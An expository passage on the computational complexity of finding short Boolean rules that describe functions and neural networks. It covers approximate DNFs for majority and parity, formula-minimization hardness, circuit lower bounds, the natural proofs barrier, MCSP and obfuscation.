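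For majority, subtracting 2εn proves nothing, because the average sensitivity is only of order √n. O'Donnell and Wimmer combined the switching lemma with a theorem about families of sets, but a shorter argument works for DNFs. It starts at a random input where ones trail zeros by a typical margin, and turns zeros into ones in random order until ones lead by a similar margin. If a rule is ε-close to majority for some fixed ε below ½, the margins can be chosen so that, with at least some fixed positive probability, the rule outputs 0 at the start and 1 at the end. When it does, its output flips somewhere along a path of order √n steps, so a random step on the path flips it with probability at least of order 1/√n. Each input has n bits to flip, so the rule's average sensitivity is at least of order √n. Blais and Tan show that a DNF with s terms that outputs 1 on half of all inputs has average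 sensitivity at most 1 + log₂ s, with a similar bound for other DNFs. A DNF that is ε-close to majority therefore needs at least 2^(c√n) terms for some constant c > 0.

An approximate rule for majority can be much shorter than an exact one because the difficulty is concentrated in the close votes, where the rule can make its errors. Parity's difficulty isn't concentrated in any such group of inputs. Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee a short rule, though. O'Donnell and Wimmer constructed a function with average sensitivity of order log n for which every DNF with at most 1% error has at least 2^(Ω(n/log n)) terms, where Ω hides a constant factor. Their function is also monotone, meaning that changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0.

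Allowing errors can also change what good rules for monotone functions look like. A classical theorem of Quine shows that using NOT doesn't make exact DNFs for these functions any smaller. Hirahara proved that NOT can help in approximation. For some monotone function, ANDs of ORs that may err in only one direction need only polynomial size with NOT, but exponential size without it.

### Most functions gain almost nothing

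The counting argument for exact formulas extends to approximate ones. A fixed formula is ε-close to at most 2^(H(ε) · 2ⁿ) functions, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = ½. There are fewer than (16n)^t formulas of size up to t, so they can approximate most functions only if t is at least about (1 − H(ε)) · 2ⁿ / log₂(16n). For 20 variables this gives the following sizes.

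| Errors allowed | Formula size needed for most functions |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 126,000 |
| 1% | 116,000 |
| 10% | 67,000 |
| 25% | 24,000 |
| 40% | 3,700 |
| 45% | 910 |

Most functions of 20 variables disagree with every formula of size 900 on more than 45% of inputs. One of the two constant answers, "always yes" or "always no", is right on at least half of inputs, so formulas this short offer almost no improvement on a constant answer. Most functions of 100 variables require formulas of size about 3 × 10²⁵ even when errors are allowed on 49% of inputs.

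Blais and Tan use the same kind of count to show that a DNF for a typical function needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n terms at any fixed error rate below ½. They also prove that O(2ⁿ/log n) terms are enough for every function. Their method turns a few randomly chosen 0 outputs into 1s, which creates small blocks of inputs whose outputs are all 1. One term can cover a whole block, but each block contains only about log n inputs, so this reduces the number of terms only slightly. Parity, the hardest function for exact DNFs, is thus exponentially easier to approximate than almost all others.

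### The distribution decides which errors are cheap

The error rates above depend on the distribution of inputs. If every input were nearly tied, with 50 or 51 ones, the random DNF for majority would be wrong 43% of the time instead of 17%. Parity becomes easy if at most one bit is ever 1, because the rule "at least one bit is 1" is then always correct.

The input distribution also matters for the lookup-table networks from the counting argument, which store arbitrary answers for K inputs. If K is small compared with 2ⁿ and all inputs are equally likely, the rule "always 0" is correct on almost every input. If only the K stored inputs ever occur, each equally often, a rule has to reproduce an arbitrary table of K answers. For most such tables, any description that is right on 90% of the entries still takes at least about 0.53K bits. Allowing errors therefore makes a very short description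 of memorized facts possible only when the stored inputs rarely occur.

### Very short formulas on real data

Real datasets are far from the typical functions of the counting argument. In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (2023), Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues used three public tables about loan applicants, breast tumours and radar signals. They turned each numerical column into a yes-or-no condition: whether the value is above the median. For each formula length, a logic solver then found a formula with the fewest errors on half of the records. The other half served as test data.

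| Dataset | Records | Available conditions | Formula size | Test error | Errors reported for other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 1,000 | 68 | 3 | 27% | 25% naive Bayes, 24% neural network |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 4 | 4.7% | 2.6% naive Bayes |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 351 | 34 | 4 | 14% | 10% naive Bayes, 4% neural network |

The paper's own measure of length also counts connectives, which gives 6, 8 and 7. The credit formula grants a loan to every manager, and to anyone else unless their account is overdrawn and the loan runs longer than the median. The formula is easy to read, but granting every loan would be wrong only 30% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the dataset are good risks.

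Longer formulas always fit the training records at least as well as shorter ones, but beyond a certain length the improvement comes from accidents of the sample. Jaakkola and colleagues bound this overfitting by showing that, for a classifier that uses k conditions and N records, the lowest achievable error on the sample understates the lowest achievable error in general by at most ½√(2^k/N) on average. That is 4.5 percentage points for three conditions and 1,000 records, but over 50 points for ten conditions, which makes the bound useless. In the experiments, the researchers stopped at the length where the error on the test records levelled off. Because they used those same records to choose the length, the errors in the table are slightly too low.

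The later experiments of Jaakkola and colleagues with cut-offs computed from the data avoid this problem. They set aside a tenth of each dataset's records for the final test and repeated this ten times, so that every record was used for testing once. They used 70% of the remaining records to find formulas and 30% to choose the formula length. The search stopped once accuracy on that 30% had fallen below its previous best twice in a row. They compared the formulas with XGBoost and random forests, which combine tens to thousands of decision trees. The formulas' accuracy came within one percentage point of these methods on a bank-marketing dataset and within four on German credit, where the gap was largest. The average formula length, counting connectives, ranged from 2.3 to 8.8.

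One breast-cancer formula classifies a tumour as benign unless one of three measurements reaches its cut-off, and it was correct on 97.1% of the final test records. The average search time per split ranged from 19 seconds to more than five days on a computing cluster, while the tree-based methods took less than five minutes on a laptop.

### Predicting labels and matching a network

These experiments measure how well formulas predict the labels in a dataset, such as whether a tumour was benign, not how well the formulas describe a neural network trained on the same data. On the radar data, the formula had 14% error and the network 4%. If both figures held on the same records, the two would disagree on between 10% and 18% of them.

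The 2023 paper outlines how to adapt the method to a network by running the network on many inputs, recording its outputs in place of the labels, and searching for a short formula as before. It reports no such experiment.

There is also reason to expect longer formulas in that setting. On real data, overfitting sets in early because the records are few and the labels noisy, so a longer formula brings no benefit. A network can label any number of inputs, and a deterministic network always gives the same input the same label, so longer formulas can keep capturing more of its behaviour. Good short formulas for data on a few hundred patients therefore do not show that a network trained on those patients has a good short description.

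### A rule with 99% agreement

Suppose a hospital uses a network to screen 100,000 prescriptions, and the network blocks 6,000. In 5,000 of these, the dose is above the legal limit. In the other 1,000, the dose is normal, but the patient has kidney disease and would be taking two drugs that are dangerous together for such patients. The rule "block if the dose is above the limit" agrees with the network on 99% of prescriptions, but it lets through all 1,000 dangerous combinations.

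The agreement rate does not reveal this omission, because a rule that missed 1,000 harmless borderline doses would have the same score. Searching for the shortest rule with 99% agreement tends to leave the combination out, since it takes three conditions to describe and covers only 1% of cases. The 99% also does not carry over to other patients. In a kidney ward where half of all prescriptions contain the combination at normal doses, the rule would agree with the network at most half the time.

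A partial remedy is to measure errors relative to the rarer output. *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's* (2017) considers functions that output 1 on a small fraction μ of inputs and limits errors to a fraction εμ of all inputs. In the hospital μ is 6%, and the dose rule errs on 1% of prescriptions, so its ε is 1/6. The rule "never block", which agrees with the network on 94% of prescriptions, has ε = 1. But this measure still averages over everything the network blocks. If the combination had occurred in only 60 of the 6,000 blocked prescriptions, the dose rule would have ε = 1/100 and would still miss all 60.

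## Finding the shortest equivalent formula

The formula (p AND q) OR (p AND NOT q) OR (q AND r) has six variable occurrences. Its first two terms differ only in whether q is negated, so one of them is true exactly when p is, and the formula simplifies to p OR (q AND r), which has three. Three is the minimum because each variable affects the output on some input and so must appear at least once.

The Minimum Equivalent Expression problem (MEE) is to decide, given a formula and a number k, whether some equivalent formula has at most k variable occurrences. For the formula above, the answer is yes for k = 3 and no for k = 2. If a classifier is given as a formula, this is the problem of finding its best exactly faithful global explanation, where readability is measured by size, a measure Jaakkola defends.

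Finding the shortest formula for a network is at least as hard as MEE, even though a network is a circuit rather than a formula. Threshold gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, so any formula can be rewritten as a network of about the same size. A fast method for finding the shortest formula for a network would therefore also solve MEE quickly. Jaakkola and colleagues define a version of the problem in which the original and the explanation may be in different languages, such as a neural network and a small decision tree.

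### Guessing and confirming

MEE is in Σ₂ᵖ because the answer is "yes" exactly when some formula with at most k variable occurrences agrees with the original on every input.

Confirming that a candidate is equivalent to the original formula is enough to make the problem hard. For k = 0, the only candidates are the constants "always 1" and "always 0", so MEE amounts to deciding whether the formula's output ever changes. Running the formula on one input shows which constant it would have to be, but deciding whether it gives that value on every input is coNP-complete.

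Minimization is easier for very limited rule languages. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* shows that, for formulas built from a fixed set of connectives, minimization is fast if the connectives are all ANDs, all ORs, or all XORs (parity gates), and coNP-hard in every other case. For example, a formula with only parity gates can only compute the parity of some of its variables, or the negation of that parity. The whole function can therefore be determined by evaluating the formula on the all-zero input, then setting one variable at a time to 1 to see which ones change the output.

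### From 1979 to 2026

Versions of this problem led Meyer and Stockmeyer to define Σ₂ᵖ and the classes above it in the early 1970s. Garey and Johnson listed the exact difficulty of MEE as an open problem in 1979. In 1997 Hemaspaandra and Wechsung proved that MEE is at least as hard as every problem that a fast method could solve with NP questions asked all at once. A year later Umans showed that the DNF version, in which both the given and the shortened formula are DNFs, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but the general case took another decade to settle.

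Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, attributes the slow progress on MEE to the difficulty of proving lower bounds on formula size. A reduction to MEE needs such bounds because it must produce formulas that provably have no short equivalent whenever the answer to the original problem is no. Buchfuhrer and Umans used only very weak bounds to prove in 2008 that MEE is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under Turing reductions.

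A Turing reduction may call a hypothetical MEE solver several times and compute with the answers. A many-one reduction is stricter and must translate the original question into a single MEE question with the same answer. Buchfuhrer knew of no simple way to make the proof many-one, and *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, a catalogue by Schaefer and Umans (2002, updated until at least 2008), listed the question as open. In October 2026 Jaakkola published a many-one reduction that OpenAI's model GPT-Sol-6.1 had found.

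Buchfuhrer points out that the 2008 theorem already rules out fast methods for finding the shortest equivalent formula, even methods that get instant, correct answers to NP questions, unless Σ₂ᵖ and the classes above it are much easier than researchers believe. The 2026 proof settles the problem's classification and is short enough to follow in full, but it doesn't make the problem any harder.

### A covering problem turned into a formula

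The reduction starts from Succinct Set Cover, which Umans had proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An instance of this problem is a list of n DNFs with at most three conditions per term. Each DNF is true on some input, and every input makes at least one of them true, so together they cover all inputs. The problem is to decide whether some k of them, with k smaller than n, also cover all inputs.

A tiny instance has k = 2 and three one-condition DNFs: T1 = x, T2 = NOT x and T3 = y. The answer is yes, because x OR NOT x is always true. For k = 1, the answer would be no.

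Jaakkola adds a switch variable for each DNF, here p1, p2 and p3, and two further variables q and r, which have nothing to do with those in the opening example. Two auxiliary formulas describe the switches:

- OFF, true when at least one switch is off: NOT p1 OR NOT p2 OR NOT p3
- HIT, true when some DNF with its switch on is true: (p1 AND x) OR (p2 AND NOT x) OR (p3 AND y)

The formula to be shortened is

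(OFF AND HIT) OR (r AND (NOT q OR OFF))

with OFF and HIT written out in full wherever they appear.

The possible saving is in the second copy of OFF, which can shrink to NOT p1 OR NOT p2 because T1 and T2 cover everything. This change could only affect the formula's value when q and r are 1, p1 and p2 are on, and p3 is off. In that case, either x or NOT x is true and has its switch on, so HIT is true. OFF is also true because p3 is off, so the left half of the formula already gives 1.

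Keeping p1 and p3 instead would not work, because T1 and T3 leave the input x = 0, y = 0 uncovered. With p1 and p3 on, p2 off, and q and r equal to 1, the original formula gives 1 and the shortened one gives 0.

So a small cover always produces a shorter formula. The harder direction is to show that no cleverer rewriting can save as much when there is no small cover. For this the reduction makes some variables more expensive than others. Let s be the total size of the DNFs, 3 in the example. Each variable inside the DNFs costs 1 per occurrence, each switch costs W = s + 1, and q and r each cost M = (3n + 1)W. In the example W is 4 and M is 40. The budget is

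K = 2M + (2n + k)W + s

which comes to 115.

| Part | Cost in the original | Cost in the shortened formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q and r | 80 | 80 |
| OFF AND HIT | 27 | 27 |
| Second copy of OFF | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 119 | 115 |

MEE has no weights, so the reduction simulates them by replacing each variable of weight w with an AND of w new variables. Any formula for the expanded function is at least as large as the smallest weighted size of a formula for the original function. This is because keeping only the variable that occurs least often in each group, and setting the others to 1, gives a formula for the original function whose weighted size is no more than the size of the expanded formula. The tiny instance thus becomes the ordinary MEE question of whether a formula with 94 variables and 119 variable occurrences has an equivalent with at most 115 occurrences.

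### Why a cheap formula contains a small cover

Suppose some equivalent formula has size at most K. We can assume that its NOTs stand directly in front of variables, since moving them there does not increase the formula's size.

When all the switches are on, OFF is false and the function reduces to r AND NOT q, so both q and r must occur. Three occurrences in total would count for 3M, which exceeds K (120 against 115 in the example). So each occurs exactly once, r without a NOT and q with one.

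Another subformula joins at each gate on the path from the single r to the top of the formula. Let α be the OR of the subformulas that join at OR gates, and let β be the AND of those that join at AND gates. The claim is that the formula is equivalent to α OR (r AND β), which has the same size because it has the same leaves.

Such a rearrangement is not valid in general. For example, (r OR g) AND h is not equivalent to g OR (r AND h), because only the second is true when g is true and h is false. The rearrangement is valid here because every subformula g that joins at an OR gate is true only on inputs where OFF AND HIT is true. To see this, take an input where OFF AND HIT is false and q is 0. The output then equals r. If g were true, the OR gate above it would be true whatever r is, so r could not affect the output. So g is false, and changing q to 1 can't make it true, because q occurs only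 with a NOT.

Setting r to 0 and then to 1 shows what the two parts compute:

- α is equivalent to OFF AND HIT.
- α OR β is equivalent to NOT q OR OFF.

In OFF AND HIT, turning a switch on can change the output in either direction, because it can make HIT true or OFF false. Each switch must therefore occur in α at least once with a NOT and at least once without. These 2n occurrences take up 2nW of the allowed length, and q and r take up 2M. That leaves at most kW + s for everything else, which is less than (k + 1)W because s is less than W. So β contains at most k switches. In the example, 11 is left, which is enough for two switches of length 4 but not three.

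The DNFs that belong to the switches in β form a cover. If they didn't, some input would make all of them false. Suppose that, on that input, the switches in β are on, all the others are off, and q is 1. At least one switch is off, so OFF is true. But every DNF with its switch on is false, so HIT is false and so is α. Since α OR β has to be true whenever OFF is, β must be true. Turning on the remaining switches leaves β true, because none of them occurs in β. But OFF is now false and q is 1, so α OR β must be false, which is a contradiction.

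The 2008 proof also used a heavy variable, z, and a formula of the form D OR (z AND (NOT x₁ OR … OR NOT xₙ)), where D is a DNF that any short equivalent must contain in some form. The right size budget depended on the size of the shortest formula for D, which nobody could write down in advance, so Buchfuhrer and Umans had to find the budget by binary search, calling the hypothetical MEE solver at each step. The 2026 reduction has a similar unknown, since the DNFs inside HIT may also have a more compact form. But this changes the total size by at most s, which is less than the size added by one switch, so it can't affect how many switches fit within the budget.

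However, the instances are very special. Because of the weights, the formula that the reduction produces is within 12.5% of the minimum length even before it is shortened. In the example, its length is 119 and the minimum is 115. So the proof does not show that it is hard to find a formula at most twice as long as the shortest one. The shortest equivalent formulas are also far from readable, because they still mention every variable, and even the tiny example has 94.

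### Coming close to the minimum

A reader doesn't need the shortest formula, only a reasonably short one. That turns out to be hard in the worst case too, and a small construction from *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* is enough to show it. Take two formulas F and H, and combine them with m new variables:

(F AND H) OR ((F OR H) AND z₁ AND z₂ AND … AND zₘ)

If F and H are equivalent, the whole formula is equivalent to F. If they differ on some input, fixing their variables at that input leaves z₁ AND … AND zₘ, which needs m variable occurrences. In the paper, m is just large enough to exceed the size of F, but it can be larger. If F has size 100 and m is a million, the shortest equivalent formula has either at most 100 variable occurrences or at least a million. A fast method that always came within a factor of 9,000 of the minimum would distinguish these cases and so decide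 whether F and H are equivalent, which is a coNP-complete problem.

This obstacle comes entirely from confirming equivalence, so a perfect solver for NP problems would remove it. Buchfuhrer notes that the 2008 reductions are too fragile to determine whether good approximation would then be possible for general formulas.

Even approximating the size of the smallest DNF equivalent to a given DNF is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Umans proved this in 1999 for approximation to within a certain power of the input size. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σ₂ᵖ minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) raised the exponent from just under 1/4 to just under 1/3. For a DNF of size n, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to find the minimum size to within a factor of n^(1/3−ε), for any fixed ε > 0. The cube root of a million is 100, but the theorem only concerns growth and does not guarantee this gap at any particular size.

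Dick and Umans start from the problem of taking a DNF and a set of conditions that guarantees output 1, and finding the smallest subset that still guarantees it. This is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate to within almost a factor of n. They build a new DNF that needs m terms for each condition kept in the subset, plus m terms regardless of the subset. An equivalent DNF that is longer than the shortest one by some factor then gives a subset larger than the smallest one by about the same factor. But the new DNF has size around n³, so a factor of n is only about the cube root of its size.

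Even pruning a rule list is hard, although every rule in the answer must come from the original list. Here Dick and Umans prove hardness to within a factor of n^(1/2−ε). A small example shows how pruning goes wrong. The function "A, B and C are not all equal" has a DNF with six terms:

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A) OR (A AND NOT C) OR (C AND NOT A) OR (B AND NOT C) OR (C AND NOT B)

Deleting the last two terms doesn't change the formula's output. Each of the four remaining terms covers an input that no other remaining term covers, so the pruning stops. But three of the original terms would have been enough: A AND NOT B, B AND NOT C, and C AND NOT A.

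For one version of pruning, Dick and Umans also give a method that matches the lower bound. It works when every variable affects the output, and it needs random choices and a solver for NP problems. If the DNF has at least √n variables, the method returns it unchanged. Any equivalent DNF must contain all of those variables, so the original is at most √n times as long as the shortest one. If there are fewer variables, the method builds the list greedily, repeatedly adding the rule with the best estimated ratio of newly covered inputs to conditions. The resulting list is longer than the shortest one by a factor of at most about the logarithm of the number of inputs. That logarithm is the number of variables, which in this case is less than √n.

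Minimization is still hard for richer rules, such as DNFs whose terms may contain parity conditions. Buchfuhrer also proved that minimizing these DNFs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under Turing reductions.

### What solvers manage on small formulas

A formula that someone is going to read has a small k. By the earlier count, there are fewer than (16n)^k formulas of size up to k, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k. In theory, an algorithm can therefore try every candidate instead of guessing one, and only confirming that a candidate is equivalent remains hard. In practice the bound is still enormous, at about 10²⁵ candidates for 20 variables and k = 10.

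Calò and Levy (2023), in *General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers*, tested three ways of searching for short equivalent formulas, which they wanted as a starting point for translating logic into English. For each size s from 1 to 20, they generated 100 random formulas with about √s variables. They counted both connectives and variables towards size, so their largest formulas have at most ten variable occurrences.

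Their brute-force method tests every candidate in order of length, starting with the shortest, and compares each with the original on one input at a time. They estimate that a wrong candidate fails after fewer than two inputs on average, so the running time depends almost entirely on the number of candidates. With ten variable occurrences, four variables and three kinds of two-input connective, their formula gives about 10¹⁴ candidates, not counting NOTs.

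The second method goes through the same candidates but uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for an input that makes a formula true, for each comparison. This method was faster than brute force by a roughly constant factor.

The third method uses a solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which can contain "there is" and "for all". Calò and Levy describe an empty tree of a given depth, with variables that choose the connective or input at each node. They ask whether there is a way to fill the tree so that, for all inputs, it gives the same output as the original. This question combines the guess and the confirmation of Σ₂ᵖ, and the solver can rule out many candidates together.

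The QBF method clearly outperformed the other two. All three finished in under a second on most formulas, but a few formulas took the other two so long that their average time rose to about an hour near size 20. Some runs at sizes 15, 18, 19 and 20 reached the limit of 20,000 seconds. Calò and Levy left these runs out of the averages, which are therefore too low.

The formulas also shrank to roughly the square root of their original size. This is a poor guide to how much formulas extracted from networks would shrink, because a random formula that repeats four or five variables many times is highly redundant. Formulas with so few variables can also be minimized from a full truth table.

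Chip designers face the same problem for circuits, where every gate takes up space. Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider (2023) report in *Circuit Minimization with Exact Synthesis* that SAT-based methods could find a guaranteed smallest circuit only up to about ten gates. For larger circuits, the researchers replace small pieces one at a time, each with the best possible version. The new piece can compute a different function from the old one as long as the whole circuit's output stays the same, which often allows a smaller replacement.

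The first version, *Circuit Minimization with QBF-Based Exact Synthesis*, used a QBF solver for the pieces and made circuits substantially smaller. *eSLIM* switched to a SAT solver, which was considerably faster. Improving a circuit piece by piece can still stop well short of the minimum, as pruning did in the six-term example, and it produces a circuit rather than a formula.

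## Deciding whether a short description exists

Suppose a team spends months looking for rules that match its network exactly and finds no rule set of size below a million. One may still exist, since minimization is hard in the worst case and the team cannot try every candidate. To conclude that none exists, the team needs a lower bound on rule-set size for the particular function its network computes.

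Khrapchenko's theorem, which showed that parity on 21 bits needs a formula of size 441, can sometimes give a modest lower bound on the size of a formula that matches a network exactly. The bound depends only on how often single-bit flips change the output, which anyone who can run the network can estimate from random inputs. If an average of 100 flips per input change the output, both among inputs with output 1 and among inputs with output 0, the formula must have size at least 10,000. But for 1,600 input bits the bound can never exceed 1,600², or 2.56 million, and the theorem gives no comparable bound for circuits.

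### Hard functions that nobody can name

Shannon showed by a counting argument that almost every function of n bits needs a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates. For an explicitly described function, the best proven lower bound on circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates is only about 5n, according to *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* by Carmosino, Dang and Jackman. That is 8,000 gates for 1,600 input bits. No one has ruled out that every problem in NP has circuits whose size grows only in proportion to the input length.

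The 3.1n lower bound given earlier applies to circuits that may use any two-input gate, including parity. *A (17/7 - o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) reports that Mishra and Santhanam have since raised it to about 4n. The paper's own theorem, which has a computer-checked proof, is about 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some input makes an AND of three-condition ORs true. It shows that 3-SAT needs at least about 2.4 gates per bit of input, though most researchers expect it to need more than polynomially many gates.

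These proofs use gate elimination. They fix one input bit at a time, choosing the bit and its value to make several gates redundant, and count the gates removed. With n input bits, removing a constant number of gates per step can only give a bound proportional to n.

The record lower bound for formulas is close to n³, and its proof uses Shannon's hard functions without having to identify one. Andreev's function reads 2n bits. The first n are the truth table of some function h of log₂ n bits. The other n form log₂ n rows, whose parities select the table entry to output. A formula for Andreev's function has to work for every table, so the proof can set the first n bits to the table of a hard h, which needs a formula of size nearly n. It then fixes most of the other bits at random, leaving a few free in each row. Håstad proved in 1998 that leaving a random fraction p of the variables free shrinks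 a formula to roughly p² times its size. The shrunken formula can still compute h, because the free bits can give each row either parity, so its size is still nearly n. With p around 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, the original formula must have size close to n³. The factor p² is the best possible, so this method can't prove a much larger bound.

The lower bounds for shallow circuits have also improved only slightly. For three layers, parity's bound of 2^(c√n) was the best known for four decades. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found an explicit function that needs larger circuits, but the bound implicit in OpenAI's proof improves the exponent by less than a factor of √(log log n).

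Results about arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, address a different problem. *Arithmetic circuit lower bounds from sumset expansion* (2026) cites explicit polynomials of degree r in n variables that need on the order of n log r operations, and superpolynomial lower bounds for constant-depth circuits. These bounds don't carry over to Boolean circuits because an arithmetic circuit has to produce one particular polynomial, while a Boolean circuit only has to give the right values on 0s and 1s, where x² equals x.

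### The natural proofs barrier

Razborov and Rudich gave the best-known explanation for this lack of progress in the 1990s. Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026), in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, set it out. A lower-bound proof is natural if it relies on a property of truth tables that meets three conditions:

- Usefulness: the hard function has the property, and no easy function does.
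- Largeness: a noticeable fraction of all functions have it.
- Constructiveness: a program can check it quickly, given the truth table.

Khrapchenko's theorem fits this pattern. In a random function, flipping an input bit changes the output with probability ½, so both averages are close to n/2 and their product is close to n²/4. Almost all functions therefore have the property "the product is at least n²/5". No function with a formula smaller than n²/5 has it, and a program can check it by going through the truth table.

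If secure pseudorandom functions exist, as cryptographers believe, no natural proof can show that a function needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Each pseudorandom function has a small circuit, chosen by a random secret key, and no efficient test can tell its truth table from a random one. A natural proof would rely on an efficiently checkable property that a noticeable fraction of random functions have but no function with small circuits has. Checking for that property would distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, which contradicts their security.

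Loff and colleagues note that researchers believe pseudorandom functions exist even in TC⁰, the class of functions computed by polynomial-size networks of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers. If so, natural proofs cannot show that a function is outside TC⁰. The barrier does not explain why lower bounds have stalled at 5n for circuits and n³ for formulas, though, because nobody knows of pseudorandom functions with circuits or formulas that small.

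Loff and colleagues also prove a version that needs no cryptographic assumption. It covers proofs that use a property a small constant-depth circuit can check, which include the proofs of most known lower bounds for constant-depth circuits. They construct functions with d-layer circuits of moderate size and prove that no such check can distinguish them from random functions. The construction's security depends on the switching lemma, which is also the main tool for proving those lower bounds. For 20 layers, these methods cannot prove a bound of 2^(n^(7/15)), while the bound for parity is about 2^(n^(1/19)). For 12 layers or fewer, the theorem only rules out proving bounds of 2ⁿ or more, which no function could satisfy because every function has a DNF with fewer than 2ⁿ terms. The theorem is therefore consistent with OpenAI's three-layer result.

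### The Minimum Circuit Size Problem

The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is to decide, given a function's full truth table and a number s, whether some circuit of size at most s computes the function. MCSP is in NP because one can check a proposed circuit by running it on every row of the table. For a function of n bits, this takes 2ⁿ runs, but the table given as input is also 2ⁿ bits long. The problem of shortening a given formula is harder to place in NP this way because the formula may be exponentially shorter than its truth table.

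A fast method for MCSP would break much of cryptography. The property "has no circuit of size s" is useful by definition and large by counting, and a fast method would make it constructive. The method could therefore distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. So if one-way functions exist, MCSP is not in P, as Kabanets and Cai pointed out in 2000.

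Whether MCSP is NP-hard is still open. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, traces the problem to Soviet research in the 1950s and recounts that Levin delayed publishing the discovery of NP-completeness, hoping to include problems like this one. For satisfiability, a method that only decides whether a solution exists can also find one, by fixing one variable at a time and rerunning the method. Nobody has such a procedure for MCSP, so as far as anyone knows, deciding whether a small circuit exists might take linear time while finding it takes exhaustive search.

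Proving that the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is NP-hard is difficult partly because a proof would also settle other open questions. Murray and Williams showed that an ordinary many-one reduction from satisfiability to MCSP would prove EXP ≠ ZPP, meaning that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast, error-free randomized method. Researchers believe this but do not know how to prove it.

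Several variants are NP-hard: finding the smallest DNF for a truth table, finding the smallest circuit with several outputs, and MCSP for tables with blanks, where the circuit may output anything on the blank rows. Hirahara proved the last of these in 2022, using randomized reductions. A table with blanks is a natural model for rule extraction when only some inputs matter.

An earlier proof for tables with blanks relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that deciding whether an AND of clauses, each an OR of three conditions, can be satisfied takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm used in the refutation is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Hirahara's proof does not need the hypothesis,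 and the refutation leaves P ≠ NP open.

Ilango proved that deciding whether a complete truth table has a small circuit is NP-hard in a setting where circuits and reductions can both query the same random function. The reduction starts from a covering problem. It gives each set a secret key and each element a random message, and encrypts the message once for each set that contains the element. The truth table lists all the ciphertexts and messages. A small circuit can store the ciphertexts and the keys of a smallest cover, then decrypt the messages when needed. It can't save space by storing the messages and recomputing the ciphertexts, because that takes too many queries to the random function. Replacing the random function with a real cryptographic hash function gives a candidate for an ordinary reduction, though nobody has proved that it works.

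In 2025, Hirahara and Ilango showed that even approximating the smallest circuit size to within a constant factor is NP-hard, but only under three strong assumptions and with reductions that take slightly more than polynomial time (as described by Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026, in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*).

### Code that hides a simple rule

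A function can have a short rule that is infeasible to find from its code, as in a password check. Let H be a one-way function from 256-bit strings to 256-bit strings that never gives two inputs the same output. A program stores h = H(p) for a secret password p, and outputs 1 when H(x) = h. It computes the same function as the rule "x equals p", which is an AND of 256 conditions. Finding that rule from the program requires finding p from h, which is infeasible.

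Indistinguishability obfuscation extends this to other functions. An obfuscator uses random choices to rewrite a circuit into another that computes the same function. It is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its outputs on any two equivalent circuits of the same size.

Suppose someone pads the plain rule "x equals p" with useless gates to the size of the hash program, then obfuscates it. A fast method that recovered p from the result would also recover p from the obfuscated hash program, because otherwise one could use its success rate to distinguish the two obfuscated programs. But anyone who knows only h can write and obfuscate the hash program, so the method would invert H. In general, an obfuscated circuit hides a function's simple form at least as well as any equivalent circuit of the same size.

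Goldberg and colleagues describe a strong consensus among cryptographers that secure obfuscators exist, since researchers have built one from well-studied assumptions. Obfuscation can't hide everything, because anyone can still run the code. If a function depends on only a few bits, querying it reveals which ones. The password rule stays hidden because it affects only one input, and "always 0" is correct on all the others.

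### Data with a small exact circuit, or with no pattern anyone can use

The June 2026 theorem of Goldberg and colleagues concerns labelled data. The input is a small program that generates examples, each a string x with a label 0 or 1, and every possible x has some chance of appearing. In one case, a circuit of size at most s gives the right label for every example. In the other, no circuit predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, even if it is far larger than s (up to a subexponential function of s). Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard under randomized reductions, given two assumptions:

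- Secure indistinguishability obfuscators exist.
- No proof system is optimal. A proof system here is a fast procedure for checking proofs that a formula is always true. It would be optimal if its shortest proofs were never much longer than those of any other system.

Both assumptions are in strong, "subexponential" forms, and the second implies that NP and coNP differ.

The reduction takes a formula φ and uses obfuscation to encrypt random bits so that any input that makes φ true works as a key. Each example is a ciphertext, labelled with the bit inside it. If φ is satisfiable, a small circuit with a key built in labels every example correctly. If φ is unsatisfiable, there is no key, and the labels look random.

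Goldberg and Kabanets had already shown this much, but two gaps remained. Strings that were not ciphertexts had no label, and for an unsatisfiable φ the same ciphertext might carry both labels, so no function could fit the data. The new reduction attaches to each ciphertext a proof that it is genuine, and labels anything with an invalid proof 0. It also replaces φ with "φ OR ψ", where ψ is unsatisfiable but has no short proof of unsatisfiability. A ciphertext with both labels would amount to such a proof, so no ciphertext has both. The second assumption guarantees that suitable formulas ψ exist and that the attached proofs don't help anyone predict the labels. But it doesn't identify the formulas, so nobody can yet write the reduction as a program.

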